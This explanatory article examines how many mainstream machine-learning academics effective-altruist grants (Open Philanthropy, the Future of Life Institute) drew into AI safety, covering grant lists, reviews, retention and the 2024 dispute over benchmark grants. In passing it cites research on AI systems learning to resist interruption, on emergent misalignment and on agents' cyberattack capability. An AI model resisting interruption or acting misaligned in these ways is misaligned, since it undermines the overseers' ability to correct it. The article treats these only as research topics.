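# How many mainstream researchers did effective altruist academic funding draw into AI safety?

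## What was the funding meant to do, and who counts as drawn in?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of them have long treated risk from advanced artificial intelligence as a priority. From 2015 on, funders with ties to the movement paid professors and doctoral students to do research on AI safety, especially on preventing catastrophes from systems much more capable than those that existed then. They did this partly to bring in mainstream machine-learning researchers, few of whom then worked on the subject. No published study seems to have established how many came in because of the money, and the available evidence, from grant lists to researchers' recollections, addresses different parts of the question.

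The largest of these funders was Open Philanthropy, which started as a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell and later became independent. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, helped create it. Open Philanthropy made the academic grants discussed here before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, matters here mainly because it ran the field's first grant competition.

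### Why the funder wanted academics

The fullest early statement of the reasoning is Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. He considered this cause important because he saw at least a 10% chance that AI would transform society within 20 years, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He considered it neglected because only a few organisations concentrated on the risks, even though AI research was a large field with plenty of corporate money. Most of those organisations had links to the EA community, and their staff overlapped very little with people who had experience in mainstream AI research. Mainstream researchers also had little reason, "culturally and institutionally", to take an interest. Karnofsky wanted leading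 researchers in AI and machine learning to take leading roles in thinking about the risks, and he saw a gap that a philanthropist could help to close.

Karnofsky could have closed some of the gap by giving more to existing organisations, and he did expect to fund them. But funding academics could also win the support of leading researchers, and he feared that pushing lines of research without that support would make the whole subject look less serious. He also thought that philanthropy is most effective over the long term, as fields grow, and that a larger community of technically skilled people would be worth having even if their first projects came to nothing. Much of his near-term goal was to increase the number of such people thinking about the problem, so a headcount is a fair test of the programme.

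Before publishing the essay, Open Philanthropy's staff asked to speak with 35 AI researchers, and 25 agreed. Most of those 25 had spent little time on the risks but seemed broadly sympathetic, while a few prominent people whom the staff expected to be sceptical declined. This small, friendly sample fits the claim that the risks were neglected, but it also hints that some researchers needed only modest encouragement to enter the field, or might have entered it anyway. Karnofsky himself worried that AI companies and academics, who had begun to show interest, might end up covering everything useful on their own and make his programme superfluous.

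A year later, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey 2017), a talk by the programme officer in charge of the grants, argued that academic machine learning already had people with the right skills but lacked a way for them to get started. Students need professors who can host them, professors need students who want to work on the topic, and both need workshops where they can meet. Money could supply all of these at once. Dewey had the highest hopes for doctoral students, who would start thinking about the problems early in their careers. He also wanted to track the field's growth so that the funder could tell which of its efforts made a difference. Growth figures alone cannot show this, because a field can grow for many reasons.

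The clearest statement of the aim is in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016*, which explains a $5,555,550 grant to a new centre under Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook. Staff hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and perhaps build careers on it, so that more of them would work on it "than otherwise would have". They forecast a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation, but made no numerical forecast of how many people it would bring in.

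### The programmes that supply a count

Three programmes have a list of recipients long enough to be useful.

| Programme | Awards | Sum | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI competition | 2015 | About $7 million | 37 teams |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | 2018 to 2022 | About $9 million | 41 doctoral students |
| Grants for alignment work with deep learning | 2022 | About $16.6 million | 24 named researchers |

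The 2015 competition began with a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported nearly 300 applicants for the 37 awards, which were to last up to three years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total awarded, after its staff saw more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. It described the competition as the first set of grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. But the 37 teams are a poor count of the machine-learning researchers drawn in, because some winners worked on economics, policy or autonomous weapons, and one team was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which already specialised in AI risk.

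The fellowship paid for individual doctoral students instead. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) listed a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support, and tuition and fees, every year until the end of the fifth year of the PhD. Students could apply with an interest in any research topic within AI. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, told a mailing list for women in machine learning that students who already had funding could apply too, so a fellowship did not always decide whether someone could afford to do a doctorate. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* has seven names, and its lists for 2019, 2020 and 2022 have eight, ten and eleven. FLI paid half the cost of five fellows in the last class. Open Philanthropy wrote of four fellows in the 2021 class but then described five. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship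 — 2021 Class* also has five, so the total across all five classes is more likely 41 than 40.

The 2022 grants had a narrower scope. Open Philanthropy asked for projects on alignment, which it defined as the problem of building AI systems more capable than their designers that robustly try to do what the designers intended. Applicants could normally request up to $1 million over two years and had to choose one of four directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), or truthful and honest AI. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* first gave a total of $14,459,002 for 24 recipients. Good Ventures' version, which has the same title and an amount updated in May 2025, gives $16,604,737. It also lists 24 recipients, but four university researchers have replaced four people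 without an institution, so a success rate calculated from these grants could depend on which list is used.

University centres received larger sums over longer terms. After its 2016 grant, Russell's centre received a renewal of $11,955,246, which Good Ventures lists as *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms for work by Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau, Doina Precup and others.

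The table adds up to 102 teams and individuals. The number of separate people who led funded work is different, because a team can have several members and some names recur. Ruth Fong was a fellow in 2018 and won a 2022 grant as a researcher at Princeton. Michael Wellman, another 2022 winner, was already one of Russell's collaborators at the Berkeley centre. As Dewey pointed out, an academic grant usually pays for part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students, who rarely appear on a list of grantees. Counting professors and fellows is easiest, but it could miss a good part of the effect.

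### One professor, several answers

Even a perfect list of recipients would not settle which of them the money drew in, because that depends on how "drawn in" is defined. Until 2021, a hypothetical professor named Hale studies why image classifiers fail on blurred or altered photographs. In 2022 an EA funder gives her $600,000 for two years to find out whether language models report what they internally represent as true. She and two doctoral students publish three papers on it. By 2026 the grant has ended and Hale works on the reliability of software that reads hospital scans. One of the students has joined the safety team of an AI company, and the other has left research.

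A mainstream researcher is someone with training or an established position in machine learning or a related field who was not doing AI safety research before the funding. Whether Hale was one depends on what counts as safety research. The narrow definition covers work on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their designers did not intend), loss of control or catastrophic misuse of advanced AI. The broad definition adds robustness, fairness, explainability and the reliability of present systems. Hale was outside the field in 2021 under the narrow definition and entered it with her grant. But her earlier work on altered photographs was robustness research, so under the broad definition she had already been in the field for years and the grant cannot have drawn her in. The broad definition therefore makes the field larger but leaves people like Hale out of the count of newcomers. The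 size of the field and the number of recruits should be measured using the same definition.

Open Philanthropy's own interests fell on both sides of this border. Its list of topics for the fellowship included reliability, and with it the question of how to train systems that behave as desired on inputs unlike their training data. That is close to Hale's old subject. Open Philanthropy cared about it for a different reason, since it had in mind far more capable systems whose failures could do great harm. But two papers with the same experiments can come from quite different motives, and a reader may be unable to tell which motive led to which paper.

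In its 2022 call, Open Philanthropy tried to reveal applicants' motives by requiring them to explain how a good result would help prevent specific failures of advanced AI or otherwise reduce the chance of humanity losing influence over its future. It promised to examine these explanations critically, and advised applicants to spend most of the proposal on the project's steps and hoped-for outcome. The requirement screens out people who cannot make the connection, but it does less to prevent relabelling, where researchers win a grant by describing work they would have done anyway as safety research. If Hale had already planned her language-model project out of curiosity, all three papers would appear to result from the grant even though it had not influenced her choice of topic.

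Retention is the share of funded people who still do safety research at a stated later date. A retention rate is hard to interpret without that date, the definition of the field and a list of the people counted. Hale counts as retained in early 2024, but in 2026 she does so only under the broad definition. Under the narrow definition, retention in 2026 is zero out of one if only Hale is counted and one out of three if her two students are included.

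The hardest definition is counterfactual: an additional researcher is someone who does safety research but would not be doing it without the funding. Suppose that, without the grant, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would have led Hale to work on the safety of language models a year later, with money from a company or a government. Then she was an additional researcher in 2022 but no longer one by 2024, because the grant only made her start a year earlier. The student who went to the AI company might have encountered the subject only because Hale had a grant to hire with. In that case the student is the lasting addition, but does not appear on a list of grantees.

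Open Philanthropy faced part of this problem with its first academic grant. Its staff thought it very unlikely that the extra proposals would have won money from the 2015 competition without its contribution, and fairly likely that some of the competition's successful projects would otherwise have found money elsewhere. They did not regard this as a major concern, because they also wanted to build a community and to avoid discouraging good applicants. But it is a major concern when counting additional researchers, because a researcher who would have found another funder for the same safety project was already entering the field.

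Open Philanthropy chose fellows partly for their interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to their research. This makes the fellowship's influence hard to measure. If fellows later do more safety work than their peers, that may be because the funder picked people who were already moving toward it.

### How much has to change

"Drawn in" can also mean a slight change in someone's work or a very large one. The weakest outcome worth counting is exposure to the ideas, as when a researcher reads a call for proposals, comes to a workshop, and gives the arguments some thought. Attendance records, application numbers and opinion surveys are evidence of exposure. The nearly 300 applicants of 2015 and the 397 applicants for the 2021 fellowship had at least thought about the subject for long enough to apply, though some will have been interested mainly in the money.

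The next test is whether a researcher has written a funded paper. Hale has written three. Funded papers can be found through acknowledgement analysis, which counts the papers that name a given funder in their acknowledgements, and through the progress reports that the 2022 grantees had to file every six months. This evidence shows that money reached a piece of research, but it cannot rule out relabelling or show what the authors did afterwards.

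A lasting change of topic is a stronger outcome. Showing it requires comparing what someone published before the grant with what they publish, or where they work, some years after it ended. The earlier record is important because it shows whether they were already working on safety. When Open Philanthropy funded Russell's centre, it regarded him as more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of, so his continued work on safety doesn't show whether the grant drew anyone in. The people who could have changed direction were his collaborators and students.

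The strongest outcome is a lasting shift to AI safety that would not have happened without the funding, and only this outcome adds researchers in the long run. Identifying it requires estimating what researchers would have done otherwise. Evaluators can compare funded researchers with applicants who narrowly missed out, ask researchers what led them to AI safety, or have the funder judge each case. But applicants who missed out may find money elsewhere, people tend to remember their decisions as neater than they were, and a funder has reason to judge its own grants favorably.

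These outcomes overlap only partly. A doctoral student can change direction permanently without publishing a paper that thanks the funder. An applicant who was turned down in 2015 may have kept working on the idea in the proposal, and would then count as an additional researcher despite receiving no money. But Open Philanthropy worried in 2015 that rejection would put talented applicants off safety research altogether, and a full count would have to subtract anyone deterred this way.

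## What did the funder find when it reviewed its first academic grants?

Open Philanthropy published a review of its first academic grant in April 2017, a year and a half after the 2015 competition's 37 projects began. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives the staff's opinion of what the competition had achieved and how much of that was due to Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000.

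Dewey and Howie Lempel, a former programme officer at Open Philanthropy, made most of the judgements, and both had worked on the competition. Dewey had helped FLI run it before he joined Open Philanthropy, and Lempel had been the funder's main contact with FLI. FLI's staff also reviewed the page before publication, and Open Philanthropy named no outside evaluator.

The funder's staff had little evidence to work with. They read the first-year reports of eight projects, looked briefly at the policy projects, took totals of papers and workshops from FLI, and otherwise relied on their impressions. Dewey had low confidence in his opinions of individual projects because nobody had evaluated them in depth. The staff mostly didn't name projects, to avoid harming anyone's reputation, so outsiders can't compare their opinions with what the researchers did later. They also admitted that a grant meant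 to grow a field is hard to assess. After eighteen months, a three-year project was only half finished.

### How the staff sorted the projects

Dewey and Lempel commented on five groups of projects.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's opinion | Would they have happened without the competition? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow | No opinion given |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself | Unlikely |
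| 6 | Policy and strategy work that it would probably not have funded | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| 8 | Work by people or organisations in the EA community | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
| 2 | Grants to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and its summer programme, both likely to be valuable | No opinion given |

These groups add up to 29 projects, so at least eight projects are in none of them. The staff did not say whether the groups overlap. If they do, for example because someone in the EA community led a policy project, the number left out is higher.

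The nine promising projects are the closest the review comes to a count of the work that the competition caused. But the staff included a project only if they liked it and thought it unlikely to have happened otherwise, so the nine exclude any mediocre projects that existed only because of the money. The staff also did not say whether the four projects that seemed best for field growth would have happened anyway. If none of them would have, the competition caused at least 13 of the 37 projects, or about a third. The eight EA projects received more than a fifth of the awards. The people running them were probably going to do similar work anyway, and the staff saw only minor benefits in associating them with the other winners.

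Even a project that started because of the competition did not necessarily add a new safety researcher, because a professor can take on a small extra project without changing direction. The grants were small enough to make this plausible. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which was less than the staff expected a single graduate student to cost. This surprised them, although their own account of the grant from 2015 contains a likely explanation. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win, and it had lowered the average award to fund more projects.

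Small awards may also have put off some of the people Open Philanthropy most wanted to attract. In 2015 several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing because the proposals were long and the money was modest. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. Staff suspected this was partly why deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. This was a serious gap in a programme meant to attract mainstream machine-learning researchers, since deep learning was already at the front of the field and is now the basis of nearly all leading AI systems.

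### What Open Philanthropy's own money changed

Most of these judgements are about the whole competition, which Elon Musk's donation had already made possible. When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 eventual winners were below the bar for funding. Its grant works out to about $148,000 for each of those eight projects. According to their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

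In 2015, the staff thought it very unlikely that FLI would fund the extra projects without Open Philanthropy's money. By 2017 they were less sure, and thought it plausible that FLI would have funded some of the eight anyway by making other grants smaller. The extra money therefore added at most eight projects.

Open Philanthropy also influenced the choice of winners through Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised it and joined the review panel. Amodei argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, and 10 advanced. Four of them won grants, and the staff believed the panel would probably have rejected these four in the first round without him. The staff did not say whether any of the four were also among the eight below the bar. If none were, Open Philanthropy's involvement could account for as many as 12 of the 37 awards. But a panel with a limited budget may have to turn down one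 applicant to fund another, so Amodei could have changed which researchers received money without changing how many did.

Some of the help was practical. Musk's donation had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years, so FLI would have struggled to spend all of it if it funded any projects that lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's money made shorter projects easier to fund. Lempel also helped rework some budgets to fit the three-year schedule, and the staff thought about ten projects would probably have lost some of their value otherwise. This help may have improved the funded work, but it is weak evidence that anyone new entered the field.

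The staff thought that the competition had helped the field as a whole by prompting researchers in neighbouring areas to consider what they could do on safety, and by making the subject look more legitimate. They judged that their own money had probably added relatively little to these benefits, because the competition would have gone ahead without it. The dates support this judgment. Initial proposals were due on 1 March 2015. By the end of that month, Max Tegmark, FLI's president, reported in *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) that applicants had asked for about $100 million in total and that reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. Open Philanthropy did not tell FLI that it planned to contribute until around May, so the promise of its money can't have persuaded anyone to apply and could only increase the number of applicants who won grants.

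Lempel still thought taking part had been worth the money, but he was less confident that it had been worth the substantial time he spent on it.

### What 43 papers and 87 workshops measure

The review's only output figures are 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, which Open Philanthropy offered as a rough indication of how much researchers had been exposed to safety ideas. Both totals came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and also appear in its *2016 Annual Report* (2017).

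The 87 workshops include those that grantees only took part in as well as those they organised. In the same report, FLI wrote that the grants had paid for 15 workshops and five academic courses, and that grantees had participated in more than 60 workshops and conferences. Most of the 87 would therefore probably have taken place anyway. Grant money did support Jacob Steinhardt's workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had been good for the field, though Steinhardt was also one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. A workshop at such a conference could reach researchers who had never thought about AI safety, but FLI did not publish a count of newcomers.

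The figure of 43 papers is also less reliable than it looks. FLI's list of publications for 2016 has 42 titles, including a technical report, a working paper and several preprints, which may not have been peer reviewed. The list links all but one of the titles to 18 of the 37 grant recipients. About half of the teams therefore had nothing on the list a year and a half after winning their grants, although some of them had money for meetings or teaching rather than research. Six of the papers came from the grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which already worked on AI safety.

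The papers' subjects also vary widely. Some are narrow safety research. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues wrote about how a machine could learn a person's goals by working with that person. Stuart Armstrong at Oxford and Laurent Orseau at Google DeepMind wrote about training a system so that it does not learn to resist interruption. Other papers on the list concern methods for keeping personal data private or for approximating difficult calculations in statistics. FLI explained how each could contribute to safety, but many readers of these papers would have regarded them as ordinary computer science. The total of 43 counts both kinds of paper equally.

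The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) credited the grantees with 33 more papers in 2017 and with taking part in 118 conferences and workshops. These were the same 37 teams, so the extra papers show that the teams were still working, not that more people had joined them. FLI now considered research on near-term safety "more firmly established", and in December 2017 it opened a second, much narrower competition for work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks.

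### The worry about old work under a new name

In 2017, Open Philanthropy was somewhat more worried than when it made the grant that researchers were relabelling existing work as AI safety research. Of the staff's findings, this matters most for counting recruits. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to find or solve open problems in controlling AI systems and making them reliable. The staff did not say how many of the 37 projects they suspected of relabelling, or which ones.

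The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had tried to prevent this. In its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), it asked for research that would otherwise not happen for lack of money. It expected good candidates for its grants to be generally poor candidates for funding from government agencies or companies. Finalists had to list their other funding and explain how the project fitted into their present research. FLI also told applicants that they did not need earlier publications on the subject, because it wanted to encourage people to enter areas new to them.

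But the eligibility rules were broad. As a rule of thumb, any project focused on making AI more robust or beneficial was eligible, and applicants could propose work on a present-day problem if solving it was likely to be a first step towards solving a long-term one. A specialist in computer security or software verification could qualify with a project they already planned to do.

One of the summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* shows how hard it is to judge from outside whether a grant drew researchers into AI safety. The project concerned program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a user's few examples of what it should do. Existing tools tended to return something that fitted the examples literally but wasn't what the user wanted. The researchers planned to borrow from linguistic research on how listeners work out what a speaker means.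 Getting a machine to follow someone's intention and not just the literal instruction is a real safety problem, but it's also an obvious next step for anyone who already works on program synthesis. The summary doesn't indicate what the researchers would have done without the grant.

A relabelled grant can still be useful, because a researcher who has to explain how a project relates to safety may become interested in the question. The staff hoped the competition would have this kind of effect on people in neighbouring fields. Dewey and Lempel could not yet check whether it did, because most of the grants were still running.

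### Possible effects on government funding

If the competition had led government agencies to fund safety research, it could have drawn in many more people than those on the 37 teams. Dewey and Lempel saw two possible cases of this, both in the United States.

The better documented one involves the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) invited proposals on systems that monitor themselves, recognise their own limits and continue to behave as intended after deployment. According to Open Philanthropy, Stuart Russell had argued for including language similar to FLI's call. Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director listed as a contact in the letter, had approached Russell partly because of FLI's January 2015 open letter on AI research priorities. Open Philanthropy's staff were not sure whether the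 grant competition had anything to do with it.

The research that the competition funded can't have prompted NSF's letter, which is dated 28 August 2015, before the grants were due to begin in September. Any influence must have come from the open letter, the call for proposals and the publicity around them, all of which came before Open Philanthropy's contribution. NSF attributed its letter to growing interest among researchers in the area. The letter offered no new money. NSF described it as "neither a special competition nor a new program", and proposals had to compete with all the others for the existing budget. NSF's letter may have led some researchers to include safety in their proposals, but it could also have encouraged them to relabel other work as safety.

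The evidence is weaker for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The staff believed that DARPA's programme on explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand, might be related to the interest and press coverage the competition had attracted. But they had no specific information about a causal connection. The review doesn't justify counting the researchers in either government programme among those whom EA money drew in.

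The staff did conclude that academics such as Russell might have somewhat more influence on government calls for proposals than expected. Open Philanthropy later worked with NSF directly, so its involvement is clear, unlike in 2015. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a programme of basic research that the agency set up in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

### No later evaluation

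When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy said it planned to write publicly about the projects' progress, and it did so at the halfway point in the 2017 review. It does not seem to have published another evaluation, either of the finished projects or of its later academic grants. Of those later grants, the doctoral fellowship, the 2022 alignment grants and the two grants to Russell's centre came to about $43 million, compared with the $1.2 million contribution that staff assessed in 2017.

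In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), Alexander Berger, who runs the organisation, wrote that the research mentorship programmes it funds were producing some of the top technical talent in AI safety. His main example was MATS, which was training more than 100 people a year, one of whom had recently won a best-paper award at a leading AI conference. Berger described these trainees as aspiring safety researchers, so many of them had presumably chosen the field before they applied. Their success is not evidence about whether a grant can bring in an established professor who works on something else.

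## How many funded professors still work on safety?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the professors whom EA funders paid to work on AI safety, or of how many still do. Public records alone would not be enough for a complete count. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview of the field's funders, could not put a total on the grants that are not public. Even public grants can be hard to find. For example, the 2022 list of alignment grants leaves out the Cornell professor Lionel Levine, whose alignment research received $342,645 according to Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research*. Open Philanthropy has continued to fund professors under its new name, Coefficient Giving. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced $412,500 over two years to make AI systems safer.

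80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with close ties to EA, publishes a directory called *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*. It has 58 names, including all 19 university researchers on the 2022 grant list, but whoever compiled it probably copied those 19 from the grant list. The directory uses some of the same headings and repeats the list's misspelling of Tatsunori Hashimoto's surname as "Hashimo". Being in the directory is therefore evidence of little more than having once won a grant, and the complete overlap can't be treated as a 100% retention rate.

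Only five of the 19 are among the 63 faculty members of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Existential Safety Community*: Samuel Bowman, Roger Grosse, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, He He and Victor Veitch. Membership partly measures demand for funding, because professors apply to join and FLI invites applications from those who want money for graduate students or postdocs. Professors who aren't members may still work in the field. David Bau of Northeastern University is not a member, but he co-authored a paper on misalignment in 2026.

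### A count of the 2022 grantees

Open Philanthropy's original list for April 2022 has 24 names, 19 of them people who worked at universities, including one at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. For each of the 19, it is useful to compare what they published before the grant with what they published in 2025 or 2026. The table gives this reference's own count, based on public pages and the narrow definition of safety research.

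| Group | Professors |
|---|---|
| New to narrow safety research, and publishing it in 2025 or 2026 | 1 (Bau) |
| Already in the field before the grant | 1 (Hadfield-Menell) |
| Known to have left | 0 |
| Not established | 17 |

These figures are too incomplete to calculate a retention rate. Anywhere from one to 18 of the 19 could be newcomers who still do safety research. Finding no one who stopped is also weak evidence that people stayed, because confirming that a professor has stopped requires checking their whole recent record, not just finding one recent safety paper.

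Some of the 17 are very probably still working on safety. Bowman went on to do alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. He is hard to classify because much of his earlier work tested how well language models understand text, and whether any of it was narrow safety research is debatable. Grosse, He and Veitch were at least interested enough in safety, or in the funding, to join FLI's community.

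Earlier grants complicate the count further. Hadfield-Menell can't be a recruit of the 2022 programme, because he had already written with Stuart Russell about how machines could learn a person's goals. But FLI listed that paper among the work from its 2015 competition, so EA-linked money may have helped him into the field six years before the 2022 programme. Ruth Fong had earlier been an Open Phil AI Fellow. Counting each programme separately would miss anyone whom one programme attracted and another kept.

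Bau's case is the best documented. His *Publications* lists his work from 1994 on. Before the grant he mostly studied what individual parts of image-processing networks respond to, and how to edit those networks. None of the titles from that period concerns misalignment. The list has 36 entries for 2025 and 2026, and at least three clearly deal with harmful or misaligned behaviour. One is a conference paper on how language models represent harmfulness and refusal. Another is a preprint on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to misbehave much more widely. The third is *Agents of Chaos*, a research report with 38 authors. Many of the other entries are about interpretability, including work on protein folding and artistic styles.

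Bau therefore counts as a newcomer only if we treat interpretability as a method that can be used for safety or for other purposes. Many people in AI safety consider it safety research in its own right. On that view, Bau had been in the field since at least 2017, and there are no confirmed newcomers.

It is also unclear how much the grant influenced Bau's change of subject. Weiyan Shi, another Northeastern professor and a member of FLI's community, is the last author of both the harmfulness paper and the misalignment preprint. In machine learning the last author is usually the senior researcher on a project, so Bau may have come to these questions through a colleague. Bau had other funding too. Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern a further $562,128 for his research on language models, but according to his website, he also directs a much larger project, funded with $9 million from the National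 Science Foundation, that lets researchers study the insides of very large models.

### Four careers after the 2015 competition

The winners of FLI's first competition have had longer to stay in AI safety or leave it. Four of them took quite different paths, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show how common each path was.

Russell was already committed to AI safety when he won his award, and he remains one of its most prominent academics. Vincent Conitzer, then at Duke University, specialized in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and won an award for a project on building ethics into AI. He later moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where he set up a laboratory on cooperation between AI systems, and he is now a member of FLI's community. Of the four, he comes closest to the kind of person the competition was meant to attract, although a game theorist might well have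 become interested in how AI systems interact anyway.

Stefano Ermon of Stanford won his award for work on probabilistic inference, which was already his field. He later became much better known for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The award does not seem to have changed the direction of his research.

Long Ouyang led the 2015 project on program synthesis, which aimed to get a computer to do what its user meant. By 2022 he was at OpenAI and was the first author of its paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback to follow instructions. OpenAI presented this as alignment research, and it also made language models far more useful as products. A count of professors would leave Ouyang out, even though his later work was closely related to his grant. But this history doesn't show that he needed FLI's money to do that work.

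### How to detect relabelling

Comparing a researcher's topics before and after a grant can catch some of the relabelling that worried Open Philanthropy's staff in 2017. The comparison should start several years before the application, because people may change their topics in order to apply, and continue for at least two years after the money runs out. Someone who does not know the dates or the funders should sort the papers by what the experiments test and ignore the introductions, where authors can easily add a few sentences about advanced AI. If the experiments stay the same while alignment begins to appear in the abstracts, relabelling is likely. If the experiments start to test for something new, such as whether a model deceives its user, the topic has changed even if the methods have not. If the topic disappears when the money runs out, that suggests the grant paid for some safety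 research but did not draw the researcher into the field lastingly.

Searching for keywords is not a good substitute. A search for "alignment" would place Bau in the field 28 years before his grant, because his list includes *Solving Alignment Using Elementary Linear Algebra*, a 1994 paper from a volume on compilers for parallel computers.

Open Philanthropy's own distinctions can help with harder cases. In part of a later call for technical safety research, it preferred studies of what goes wrong when nobody is trying to make a model misbehave over studies of deliberate attacks. A researcher who went from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots is still asking much the same question, and has moved less than one who now studies why a chatbot pursues the wrong goal without any attacker.

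Researchers who did not win grants should be studied in the same way. Language models became so capable after 2022 that many people in machine learning changed topics, so a funded professor's move is little evidence of the grant's effect unless the professor moved further or earlier than similar professors without funding.

Bau does not seem to have relabelled his work, since he applied a familiar method to new models and, eventually, to new questions. His move to language models was probably under way when the grant arrived, because he co-authored a paper on how GPT models store facts that appeared at a conference later in 2022. But interpretability was one of the four directions in the 2022 call, so he could have won the grant by honestly describing work he would have done anyway. Comparing topics can't detect this, because it involves no relabelling.

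### The dispute over agent benchmarks

A similar problem came up in public in 2024 over grants for benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Cotra (2023) had announced that Open Philanthropy would fund benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with many steps and little supervision. According to its slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, Open Philanthropy offered between $300,000 and $3 million per project. The hardest tasks were supposed to take human experts at least several hours. Tests for misalignment and projects to build more capable agents were out of scope.

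In July 2024 a pseudonymous member of the EA Forum, defun (2024), objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* that two of the awards gave money for reducing the risks of AI to people who were making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* records $1,045,620 for a project under Karthik Narasimhan, who described his goal as building intelligent agents. Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* records $547,452 for one under Graham Neubig, who had co-founded a company developing an agent to write software. A good benchmark could also help make AI more capable by giving developers a target.

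Ajeya Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme, had expected better measurement to bring superhuman AI somewhat sooner. She thought the benefits were larger, because measurements could convince people that dangerous capabilities were close, if they were, and because governments and companies could tie precautions to the results. The call for proposals, quoted in *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*, asked for tests that would help researchers who disagreed about extreme risks reach "much greater agreement". At a webinar about the call, Max Nadeau said grantees would have to put some effort into building a capable agent to measure what existing models could do, but he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

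Before launching the programme, Cotra had also asked 47 other people working on AI risk whether it was a good idea, and 30 replied (*Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, 2023). Twenty-five were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Eleven of the 30 felt torn when she asked for their first instinct. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but thought it would be bad if the programme paid for large training runs on the most advanced models. Nate Soares, who had no idea, worried that the programme's tests would give people a false sense of security.

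The survey is reasonable evidence that Cotra was not acting against general opinion in her field. It can't settle defun's complaint, because the respondents judged the plan without knowing which professors would get the money. A professor who builds agents may be the best person to test them, but may also use what they learn to build better agents. Whether the grants did more good than harm depends on how the teams spent their time, which the public descriptions don't show.

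Counting these two professors among the academics whom EA money drew into safety research would inflate the total. Both had already helped to create well-known agent benchmarks in 2023, SWE-bench for software engineering and WebArena for tasks on websites, and their grants extended that line of work. Neither had to present it as anything else, because Open Philanthropy had openly asked for measurements of capability.

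Other grants under the same call fit a narrow definition of safety research better. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* grant gives $2,937,000 to a team under Percy Liang to test how well agents can carry out cyberattacks, which bears directly on catastrophic misuse. But Liang had already won an award in FLI's 2015 competition, so he was not new to this kind of funding.

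Critics sometimes supplied the safety label themselves. A similar argument that month concerned $16.7 million for a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Peter Slattery, who had ties to the laboratory, replied in *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant* (2024) that the grants were for modelling trends in AI and computing, not for AI safety. Open Philanthropy files many kinds of project under "potential risks from advanced AI", so counting every professor in that category as a safety researcher gives too high a number.

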